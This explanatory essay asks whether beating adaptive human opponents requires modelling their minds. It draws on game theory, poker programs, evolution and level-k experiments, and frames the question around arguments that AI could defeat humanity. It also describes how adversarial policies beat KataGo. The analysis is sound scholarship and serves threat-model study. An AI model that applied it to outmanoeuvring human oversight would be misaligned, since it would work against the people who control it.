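# Does defeating human opposition require modelling human minds?

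## What does it mean to model an opponent who is modelling you?

Opponent modelling means predicting what an adversary will do and choosing one's own actions accordingly. Game theorists, psychologists and AI researchers all study it. The name comes from early work on programs for chess and other competitive games, but generals and card players have always had to guess what the other side would do. It is less obvious whether anyone needs opponent modelling to win. The question bears on arguments that AI systems could one day defeat humanity, because people would presumably resist.

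A passive obstacle is a barrier that does not change in response to attempts to get past it, such as a lock that stays the same however many picks a burglar tries. Adaptive opposition consists of people who observe what an agent does and change their behaviour to stop it, such as a guard who notices scratches on the lock and moves her chair. A guard who walks the same round at the same hours whatever happens is a passive obstacle, even though she has a mind.

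The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same distinction by comparing a rock with a person. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its mass, how firmly it sits in the ground and how the hill slopes, none of which depends on his plans. A person can step aside or hit back, and which he does depends partly on how he expects the kicker to respond. In a longer example from the same entry, a fugitive must choose between three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% chance of death from cobras. If he is alone, he takes the safe bridge. But suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank and can wait at any one bridge. She will expect him at the safe one, so he has a reason to risk the rocks. She can work that out too, which gives him a reason to try the cobras. But she can follow that reasoning as well,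 along with any other he uses to choose a bridge.

### The door game

Two doors are enough to reproduce the fugitive's problem. An intruder wants to enter a building. Behind door A is something worth 3 to him, and behind door B something worth 1. A guard can cover only one door. They choose at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice, and the intruder gets nothing if he picks the door she covers. His winnings are:

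| | Guard covers A | Guard covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder picks A | 0 | 3 |
| Intruder picks B | 1 | 0 |

The guard loses exactly what the intruder takes, so this is a zero-sum game. In his Oxford lectures, *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2014) models the 1944 Allied landing in France in nearly the same way. Landing at an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and landing where the Germans are waiting is worth -1. Some contests between enemies are not zero-sum. Crawford also uses a story from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao flees by one of two roads and his pursuer Kongming lies in wait on one of them. In Crawford's version, both men prefer the comfortable main road to the awful Huarong Road, whoever wins, so their interests overlap a little.

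A player's best response is the action with the highest average payoff, given what the player expects the opponent to do. If the intruder thinks the guard will be at door A with probability *q*, his average payoff is 3(1 − *q*) from door A and *q* from door B. Door A is therefore his best response as long as *q* is below three quarters. For example, if the guard covers door A seven nights in ten, the intruder should still choose it, because its average payoff is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for door B.

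His estimate of *q* may come from theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists and computer scientists grade this ability by order, the number of mental states nested inside one another. *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, uses simulated players to explain how people play a relative of rock-paper-scissors. It describes what players of each order do, and the same scheme applies to the two doors. Suppose the intruder has tried door A on each of the last few nights and met the guard there every time.

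- Order zero: "She has been at A every night, so she will almost certainly be there again, and I will take B."
- Order one: "She wants to stop me and believes that I will try A again, so she will cover A, and I will take B."
- Order two: "She believes that I believe she will stay at A, so she expects me at B and will be waiting there, and I will take A."

At order zero, the intruder treats the guard as a part of the environment that has no mind. At order one, he assumes she has a goal and a guess about where he will go. At order two, he assumes she also has a guess about what he is thinking. Recursive modelling, which means modelling an opponent who is also modelling you, begins here. Orders zero and one both lead him to door B in this example, so his choice of B alone doesn't show whether he considered the guard's mind at all.

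The same nesting is useful to those who want to be understood. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with robots that choose their actions so that an onlooker can work out their goal. To do this, the robot has to estimate what the onlooker thinks its goal is, which is second-order theory of mind. The intruder uses the same calculation to hide their goal.

In principle the nesting never stops. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, describes how programmers limit it. To predict the guard, the program simulates her decision. The simulated guard needs a prediction of the intruder, so the program simulates him from her point of view, and so on down to a fixed depth, where the programmer supplies a simple guess such as "either door is equally likely". The program then works back up, computing a best response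 at each level. Two of the method's assumptions look doubtful in a real contest. Each player assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, which cannot be true of both, and that the other chooses optimally given their beliefs, which people often fail to do.

Modelling an opponent to greater depth also takes more computation. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how fast it grows in one standard framework, the interactive POMDP, in which a player is uncertain about both the world and the other players. With *N* candidate models of the opponent at each of *K* levels, the number of planning problems grows as *N* to the power *K*, so ten candidates and three levels already produce about a thousand.

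The numbering differs between literatures. Level-k theory, which economists use to estimate how many steps of such reasoning people take, counts from a different starting point, and de Weerd and colleagues think one of its steps corresponds roughly to order zero. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on detecting deception by agents that reason more deeply, assigns −1 to agents that treat everyone else as part of the environment. A "level 1" player in one paper may therefore be doing what a "level 0" player does in another.

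### Predicting actions, reactions and beliefs

The word "modelling" covers at least three different abilities, and people can easily use evidence about one to argue that another is needed.

The simplest kind of modelling is predicting what someone will do. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction. One example is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player assumes that the other will make each choice as often as she has in the past. An intruder could do this by tallying where the guard has stood, without knowing what a guard is for. The tally is useful until she changes her habits, after which it misleads him.

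Predicting how someone will react to one's own move is harder. If the intruder rattles door B, whether the guard will run to it can't be predicted from a tally of her usual positions. Wen and colleagues express this reaction as the probability of the opponent's action given both the situation and one's own action, and they point out that traditional opponent modelling leaves out one's own action. They illustrate the problem with a game in which one player sets a number *x*, the other sets a number *y*, and they receive *xy* and −*xy*. If each learner adjusts its own number to increase its payoff while treating the other's choice as independent, they circle the equilibrium (the point at which neither could gain by changing alone) and never reach it.

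Modelling an opponent can also mean representing what they believe you will do. This can lead to a different prediction than their past reactions would when they have missed something. Say the intruder has learned over several months that rattling door B draws the guard there nine times in ten. Tonight she is wearing headphones. Going by her past reactions, he would still expect her to run to B. If he keeps track of what she believes, he knows that she has heard nothing and has no reason to move.

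Wen and colleagues describe their method as reasoning about what opponents believe, but their formula contains only situations and actions, and a learning program can fit it to records of play. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the value of predicting reactions than of representing beliefs. A program fitted to a record with enough headphone nights would also predict the guard correctly. For this reason, researchers dispute whether good prediction of behaviour ever amounts to modelling a mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the best-known test of theory of mind.

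### What "required" could mean

"Required" is also ambiguous. The claim that defeating people requires modelling them may mean that winning without modelling them is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that it takes more resources.

The door game shows how these claims differ. If the intruder chooses a door each night by tossing a fair coin, without considering the guard, he picks the uncovered door half the time wherever she stands, so he can succeed without modelling her. But if his plan needs five successful nights in a row, success becomes unlikely. The coin gives him one chance in 32, whereas an intruder who could predict her reliably would be nearly certain to succeed. If he doesn't need five successes in a row and the guard always covers A, the coin-tosser wins 1 on half the nights, an average of 0.5 per night, while an intruder who has noticed her habit wins 1 every night. In this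 case, the only effect of not modelling her is to halve his average winnings.

The claim of impossibility is the easiest to refute, since one counterexample is enough. The claim about likelihood depends on who the opponents are and how many times the plan has to get past them. The claim that the attacker would need more resources is the weakest, and few people would deny it for opponents with predictable habits. It matters only if the attacker doesn't have those extra resources.

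### Two rival views

On one view, opponents who adapt can be beaten only by anticipating them, because an attacker who does not foresee their response is following a plan that would have worked against their earlier defences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of kicking a person, which will probably fail unless the kicker can hide his intention until it is too late to dodge. Hiding an intention means managing what someone else believes. In Crawford's example from *Three Kingdoms*, Kongming does this by lighting campfires on the road where he is waiting. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, because the military texts recommend a show of force where one is weak, and walks into the ambush. Crawford warns that this is a single case and possibly fiction, but simulations also support this view. De Weerd and colleagues report that second-order theory of mind can greatly benefit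 players in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

The strongest argument on this side is that a real guard can make moves that aren't in the table, such as bricking up door A, sending for a colleague or taking the valuables home. Nobody has a record of how she behaves in situations that have never arisen, so predicting such moves requires reasoning from what she wants and knows.

On the other view, enough strength, speed or safe play makes anticipation unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is unconscious, bound or otherwise incapacitated needs no anticipating and can be kicked downhill much like the rock. An intruder strong enough to push past the guard collects 3 at door A wherever she stands. One fast enough to see which door she has taken and reach the other before she can cross collects at least 1 every night, without having to predict her choice. An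 intruder with neither advantage can still randomise in a way that secures a certain average whatever she does. The highest average he can secure this way is his guaranteed value, which game theorists call the maximin value. Large numbers of people sometimes need no anticipating either. In a perfectly competitive market, according to the same entry, each firm can treat the others as passive features of its surroundings. Moore and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, could persuade people even though it did no better than chance on a controlled task where it first had to discover what its target knew and wanted.

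The two camps disagree more about how typical these cases are than about the cases themselves. Those who think anticipation is essential can accept that a bound man poses no strategic problem, but ask how the attacker managed to bind him. The other camp can accept that Kongming was clever, but reply that a larger army could have blocked both roads.

According to Albrecht and Stone's survey, the dominant approach to games such as chess was minimax, in which the program chooses its moves against a worst-case opponent who makes no mistakes, and so needs no information about the actual opponent. Researchers also recognised that knowledge of a real player's limitations could produce better results than minimax, so a program that ignores them may do worse. But Carmel and Markovitch, whose work the survey covers, pointed out that minimax is itself a special case of recursive modelling, in which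 the program assumes that its opponent values every position at exactly the negative of the program's own valuation. On that description, a chess program using minimax does model its opponent, but it uses the same model for every opponent.

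## Can a player beat people without any model of them?

An intruder facing the two doors can secure an average of 0.75 a night without knowing anything about the guard. He does this by entering door A with probability one quarter each night and door B otherwise.

- If the guard covers A, he gets nothing there and 1 at door B, so his average is 1 − *p*.
- If the guard covers B, he gets 3 at door A and nothing at B, so his average is 3*p*.

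Raising *p* increases the second average and lowers the first, so his worst case is best when the two are equal. Setting 1 − *p* = 3*p* gives *p* = 1/4, which makes both averages 0.75. He still averages 0.75 if the guard switches between doors. Knowing his exact odds doesn't help her, as long as she doesn't know which door he has picked tonight.

The guard has a safe strategy too. If she covers A three nights in four, he averages 3 × 1/4 at door A and 1 × 3/4 at door B, which is 0.75 either way. So 0.75 is both the most he can guarantee himself and the least she can hold him to. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded modern game theory, proved in 1928 that these two numbers coincide in every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of actions, provided that both players may randomise. If *u* is the intruder's average when he picks A with probability *p* and she covers it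 with probability *q*, this minimax theorem gives:

max over *p* of (min over *q* of *u*) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of *u*) = 0.75

Without randomising, the two numbers differ. The intruder can guarantee only 0, because the guard may be behind whichever door he picks. The guard can hold him to 1 at best, by standing at A.

The intruder's safe play averages only 0.75 against a guard who never leaves door B, when he could be taking 3 every night. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, point out the same drawback in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each option equally often only breaks even on average. In more complicated games, they add, safe play does profit from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose the guard can also sleep, leaving both doors uncovered. The intruder's safe odds stay the same, but on the nights she sleeps he averages 1/4 × 3 + 3/4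 × 1 = 1.5, twice his guaranteed value, without having to predict that she would sleep.

### Reaching the guaranteed value by trial and error

The intruder worked out his odds from the table of payoffs, but he can also find them by trial and error. After each night he notes how much more he would have taken at each door than he did, and adds that to the door's running total. These totals measure his regret. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) defines regret as the loss from not having played the single best fixed strategy, which a player can know only in hindsight. Under a rule called regret matching, he picks each door with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals.

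Say he tries door A on the first night and finds the guard there. Door B would have yielded 1, so the totals are 0 for A and 1 for B, and he goes to B on the second night. If the guard is there that night, door A would have yielded 3. The totals are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so he picks A with probability three quarters on the third night.

For a close variant of this rule, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the guard does. Low average regret is enough to give the intruder his guaranteed value of 0.75 a night. Suppose the guard has covered door A on a fraction *f* of the nights so far. Going to B every night would have earned the intruder *f* per night, and going to A every night would have earned him 3(1 − *f*). Both equal 0.75 when *f* is three quarters, and at any other *f* one of them is larger. Always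 choosing the better door would therefore have earned him at least 0.75 a night, and if he has almost no regret, he has earned almost as much as he would have by doing that.

The average shortfall can take a long time to shrink. In the door game, the theorem allows it to be up to 3√(2/*T*) after *T* nights, which is 0.42 after a hundred nights and 0.04 after ten thousand.

A player using regret matching never predicts what the guard will do. His totals contain information about where she has stood, as does the tally in fictitious play. But a player using fictitious play always goes to the door that looks best, so a guard who kept the same tally could be waiting for him every night. The guarantee for regret matching holds even if she knows the rule he uses. With other no-regret methods, he needs to know only the payoff of the door he tried, although he learns more slowly.

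### Three poker programs

When two no-regret learners play each other many times in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a pair of safe strategies. Computer scientists have used this result to build poker programs. Poker is a good test because it seems to depend on reading people. Bowling and colleagues quote a conversation in which von Neumann said that real life consists of bluffing and of asking yourself "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

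Researchers measure poker winnings in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb), or thousandths of a compulsory opening bet. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 mbb from weaker players.

Cepheus (2015) plays heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Bowling and colleagues computed one strategy covering the game's 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, which took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days. Even an opponent who knew the whole strategy and replied perfectly could win an average of only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not reliably tell the strategy from an exact solution.

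Cepheus played people on a public website, where visitors could also inspect its strategy, not in a match with professionals. It won an average of 170 mbb per hand over 3.6 million hands, but most visitors quit before finishing one hundred-hand match. Among those who played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand, which is better evidence of its strength.

Two-player poker in which players choose their own bet sizes has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work out in advance. Libratus (2017) therefore used a rough strategy for the whole game and recomputed the later betting rounds in detail as it reached them. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus beat four specialist professionals, who had twenty days to adapt, by an average of 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand over 120,000 hands.

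Libratus largely avoided exploiting its opponents' individual habits, because a player who tries to do that becomes exploitable in turn. But it did use some data about them. Each night it computed replies to some of the opening-round bet sizes that the four professionals together had used most and that its advance strategy covered poorly. Most of these replies would work against anyone. Its designers concede that one version of the procedure was riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used the replies from that version only when opponents chose that bet size most of the time.

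Pluribus (2019) plays six-player poker. It used a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, although the professionals played under constant aliases and could track its habits. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, it won 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25. A break-even program would do this well about one time in 36, so the result is less certain than Libratus's. The professionals also had fewer hands in which to find a weakness than Libratus's opponents had.

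Together, the three programs show that a player can beat skilled, adaptive people in a game with fixed rules without predicting them as individuals.

### Winning without a mind

The people who built the poker programs had thought hard about opponents, but natural selection has beaten human countermeasures without any thought. Penicillin came into general use in the 1940s, and within about a decade many hospital strains of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* were producing an enzyme that destroys the drug. Chemists responded with methicillin, which resists that enzyme, and doctors began using it around 1960. Researchers in Britain reported methicillin-resistant strains in 1961.

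Weeds have done something similar. Farmers who weeded rice paddies by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise. The plants that looked most like rice were more likely to survive and set seed, and some strains are now very hard to tell from young rice. Botanists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov.

In one sense, selection outmanoeuvred the chemists and the farmers. The chemists were adaptive opponents. They designed their drug to get round a known defence, and the bacteria still became resistant. The weeds even came to look like what farmers fail to notice, though plants know nothing about human perception.

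But manoeuvring normally means choosing a move for the reply it will provoke, and selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful against next year's drug. Selection also fails when no suitable variant appears in time. The smallpox virus, for example, never evolved a way round vaccination, which eradicated it. It would be more natural to say that the bacteria outlasted the chemists, since a few survivors replaced an enormous number of dead. Even so, they are a counterexample to the claim that winning requires a model.

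Selection also resembles no-regret learning mathematically. One standard no-regret rule multiplies the weight on each action by a factor that grows with its payoff, much as a variant's share of a population grows with its rate of reproduction. Both need many trials, including failures, to improve. An intruder can use such a method if he loses only a night's takings when caught, but not if his first arrest ends his career.

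### Where the guarantee ends

The best result a player can guarantee may still be a loss. In heads-up limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues found that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb to a perfect player, so a perfect player in the other seat loses that much to an equally perfect dealer. The game is fair only because the players take turns as dealer. The intruder in the door game also faces a loss if being caught sets him back 2. His averages become 1 − 3*p* when the guard covers A and 5*p* − 2 when she covers B. They are equal at *p* = 3/8, where he loses an average of 0.125 a night, so he should stay at home unless he can predict her.

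A guaranteed average is also a poor guide to any particular night. In the original game, if the guard always covers B, the safe strategy gets the intruder inside only one night in four. He still averages 0.75 because each of those nights is worth 3.

With more than two players, the theorem no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by moving alone. But players can be evenly spaced in infinitely many ways, so if each works out an equilibrium separately, the points they choose probably won't be evenly spaced. A player can still calculate what he would get if everyone else joined forces against him, but that is often very little. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm gave up on a guarantee and aimed only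 to beat people consistently. Their program, Pluribus, shows that similar methods can work where the theorem doesn't apply, though they may not always do so.

Shared interests are a problem even for two players. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a town, and each can wait at the station or the café. Either can toss a coin to guarantee a fifty-fifty chance of meeting, but they would do much better to think about where the other is likely to look.

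The calculation also takes the rules and payoffs as given. Libratus could respond to a bet size missing from the strategy it had computed in advance, because that bet was still a legal move in a known game. But a guard who bricks up door A changes the game itself, so the original calculation no longer applies.

An intruder can use no-regret learning without knowing the payoffs in advance, but he evaluates each door against what the guard actually did, not what she would have done if he had behaved differently. Suppose she bricks up both doors after his third visit. His regret then stops growing even though he earns nothing, because neither door would have earned him anything. He never learns that less conspicuous burglaries might have left the doors open.

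### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Most programs for large games only approximate a safe strategy, and opponents can search for the errors. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them with experience. They suggest this may be because the programs' training methods do not guarantee an equilibrium.

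The clearest case is in the board game Go, where KataGo, the strongest open-source program, normally beats top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, though amateurs could beat it. Its method was to build a small group of stones, get KataGo to surround that group with a ring, and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it could no longer save the ring.

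People can do this too. An expert amateur who co-wrote the paper won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

The attackers did use an opponent model. Their program chose its moves by using a copy of KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and a better model of an opponent would be hard to find.

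In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer wrote that he was more than 70% confident that the main cause was a lack of examples combined with KataGo's type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could learn a shortcut for judging whether stones are safe that works in over 99.9% of positions but fails for rings. He began adding ring positions to KataGo's training.

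Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds of training. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each repaired program. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of search steps the defender used per move. For KataGo, 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

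| Repair | Defender's search steps | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same defender and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same defender, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

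The repairs worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on and made new attacks harder to find, but none of them stopped a determined attacker. The transformer's losses count against the developer's explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. The researchers also found a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of such programs.

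A weakness matters only if an opponent finds it. Polaris, an earlier program for limit hold'em, narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although Bowling and colleagues later calculated that a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb from it. The professionals had to look for its errors while they played, whereas Wang and colleagues had a far easier search because they could test a copy of KataGo as often as they liked.

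### Does considering an opponent's replies count as modelling them?

Arguably, the poker programs did model their opponents, since they worked out how a rational player might reply. Carmel and Markovitch made this point about minimax in chess, and it is stronger for poker. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals their strength, and opponents fold. Before each bet, Pluribus therefore calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each. These probabilities are also what an observer who knew its strategy could infer about its cards. When Pluribus searches ahead, it lets every player switch between four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so that it doesn't underestimate the risk of a lopsided strategy. Calculating what other people could infer about you comes close to second-order theory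 of mind.

I think Pluribus had a model of its opponents if "model" covers any account of what an opponent could do or learn. But it derived that account from the rules of poker, without any data about people, and would have used the same one against another program. Beating the professionals didn't require knowing how humans differ from other competent players.

The objection also doesn't apply to regret matching or to barnyard grass, because neither considers an opponent's replies. But an intruder who relies on regret matching has to walk into the guard to find out that a door is guarded.

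## How many steps ahead do people reason about each other?

An intruder who can't risk getting caught has to guess where the guard will be without learning from earlier attempts, and the right guess depends on how far the guard has reasoned about the intruder. Economists have tried to measure this kind of reasoning since the early 1990s. They pay people, usually students, to play an unfamiliar game against strangers, and they often withhold the results so that players can't learn from one round to the next. Most players seem to reason between one and three steps ahead, though economists still disagree about what counts as a step and whether the same person takes the same number in different games.

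### Level-k theory and the cognitive hierarchy

In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not reason about others. Most economists assume that such a player picks every option with equal probability. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on:

choice at level *k* = best response to the choice at level *k* − 1

In the door game, a level-1 intruder thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either door. Door A is then worth 1.5 to him on average and door B only 0.5, so he picks A. A level-1 guard thinks he is equally likely to try either door, and covers A because she has more to lose there. The higher levels follow from these choices:

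| Level | Intruder picks | Guard covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | A | B |

From level 5 the pattern repeats. None of these players chooses at random, but someone who doesn't know their levels will see intruders and guards at both doors. The proportions may differ from those of the safe strategies. If half of all intruders are at level 1 and the rest at level 2 or 3, half go to door A, whereas an intruder following the safe strategy goes there only one night in four. People do seem to err in this direction. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that first-time players of such games tend to favour the option with the higher stakes, even in the role where the safe strategy is to avoid it.

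Level-0 players may not exist, since most estimates of their number are small or zero. Crawford and colleagues treat level 0 as a level-1 player's naive first idea of what others will do. But the assumption about level 0 still matters because every higher level builds on it. If an intruder first assumes that a guard will stand next to the most valuable thing in the building, he will pick door B at level 1. An economist who assumed a random level 0 would classify the same choice as level 2.

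Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of people at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

The model's only parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps people take. The share of people at level *k* is τ/*k* times the share at level *k* − 1, so high levels are rare, as expected if working memory limits how many steps people can take. With τ at 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

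A player at level *k* knows the relative sizes of the levels below but thinks that nobody else has reached level *k*:

believed share at level *h* = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], for *h* below *k*

With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player therefore believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

A level-1 player has a belief only about what the opponent will do. A level-2 player has a belief about what the opponent expects him to do. This is first-order theory of mind, so recursive modelling begins at roughly level 3.

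### Two thirds of the average

In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published experiments on a guessing game. Each of 15 to 18 people picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins a prize. When the fraction is two thirds, someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3. If everyone reasons that way, the best guess is 22.2, and further steps lead to 14.8 and 9.9. A player who takes *k* steps, called a level-*k* player, guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The equilibrium is 0, the only number at which another step doesn't change the guess.

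In a cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, level-2 players guess 26.7 instead of 22.2 because they expect some other players to choose at random.

Nagel's students guessed 37.2 on average on their first try at the two-thirds version. Few people in such experiments start at the equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues report that the guesses bunched around the level-1, level-2 and level-3 predictions, and that the bunches moved when the experimenters changed the fraction. Random errors around the equilibrium would not produce that pattern.

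Camerer and colleagues collected results from very different groups and estimated τ for each. Some of them are in this table:

| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
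| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Across the 24 groups in their data, the median τ was 1.3 and the mean was 1.6. They also estimated τ for 60 games of other kinds, where the median was 1.55 and half the values lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game.

The game theorists presumably knew that the equilibrium is 0, and 0 was their most common guess. But someone who knows the equilibrium and expects others to miss it should guess higher, so a guess of 19 may reflect a low opinion of others' reasoning. The estimate of τ can't separate how far players can reason from how far they expect others to reason.

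The guessing game is also a poor model of a contest between two opponents. One player among 17 hardly affects the average, so no player needs to consider what the others think of him in particular.

### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a two-player game to make this kind of reasoning as easy as possible. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request is 20, which makes it a natural level 0. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17.

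In equilibrium, players must randomise so that every request they use pays the same. A request for 20 always pays 20. A request for 19 pays 19 plus the bonus of 20 whenever the opponent asks for 20, so it pays the same only if opponents do that 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 10% must ask for 19, 15% for 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein compared these figures with the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory:

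| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Almost three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. The experimenters then asked everyone, without prior warning, to explain their choice. Nearly all the students who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning step by step from 20, though only 77% of those who chose 17 did. Students who asked for less than 17 mostly said they had guessed. Only one student reported reasoning four steps.

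People reasoned less deeply, if anything, when further steps didn't cost them money. In the original game each further step costs a shekel, which might explain why people stopped at 17, so Arad and Rubinstein ran a version in which every number below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels. In that version, 40% chose 19 and only 9% chose 17.

Arad and Rubinstein think people stop because they don't believe that others go beyond two steps. They connect this with the difficulty most people have in following a sentence that nests four thoughts, each about the next. But they point out that a player can reach level 3 without holding such a sentence in mind. The player can work out what level 0 does, then the best reply to that, then the best reply to that reply, and so on, remembering only the latest answer. A choice of 17 is therefore consistent with recursive modelling but doesn't require a player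 to picture one mind inside another.

### Identifying individual players

A single choice is weak evidence of how someone reasons. In a 2006 experiment, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games, with changing, anonymous partners and no feedback. Each player had a range of permitted guesses and a target, and earned more the closer their guess came to their target multiplied by their partner's guess.

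In one example, the first player may guess from 300 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and the second from 100 to 900 with a target of 1.5. A level-1 first player expects the second to guess 500, the middle of the second player's range, and so guesses 0.7 times that, or 350. A level-2 first player guesses 420, a level-3 player 367.5, and an equilibrium player 500. Over 16 games, each way of reasoning produces a sequence of guesses that a player is unlikely to make by accident.

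According to Crawford and colleagues, 43 of the 88 players matched one of these sequences exactly, to within half a point, in at least seven games. Twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. The other 45 players' guesses were noisier. After checking whether they had missed an important rule, the researchers left 33 of the 88 players unclassified, mostly because those players' guesses had no visible structure.

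Terri Kneeland's (2015) experiment did not require assuming any level 0. In her ring games, four players sit in a circle, and each player's earnings depend on that player's own choice and the next player's. One player has a choice that is best whatever the others do. Kneeland changed which choice that was and recorded who reacted. A player next to the changed position should react only if he expects his neighbour to be rational, and a player two places away only if he also expects his neighbour to rely on the next player's rationality. More than nine in ten of her subjects were rational, about seven in ten also relied on others' rationality, fewer than half reasoned one step further, and about a fifth reasoned at least one step beyond that. Crawford (2019), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, considers this consistent with the earlier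 estimates of levels.

People do worse when an opponent has private information. In a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, a bet went ahead only if both players accepted it, and otherwise each received 10. The state was X, Y or Z, with equal probability. The bet would pay the first player 25 and the second nothing in state X, and 5 and 30 in state Y. A first player who learned only that the state was X or Y might accept because the average payment was 15, more than the 10 for refusing. But the second player could always tell when the state was X and would then refuse, so the bet could go ahead only in state Y, where the first player would get 5. Although no bet goes ahead in equilibrium, Crawford and colleagues report that people accepted about half the time.

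### Does a person have a fixed level?

A person's level in one game may not predict their level in another, so an intruder who watched a guard play cards might not learn how she would defend the building. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested whether people keep the same level across four "undercutting" games, which resemble the 11–20 game, and across six two-person guessing games. Levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all stable across the guessing games, where even the ranking of players changed. Quizzes meant to measure strategic intelligence mostly failed to predict players' levels.

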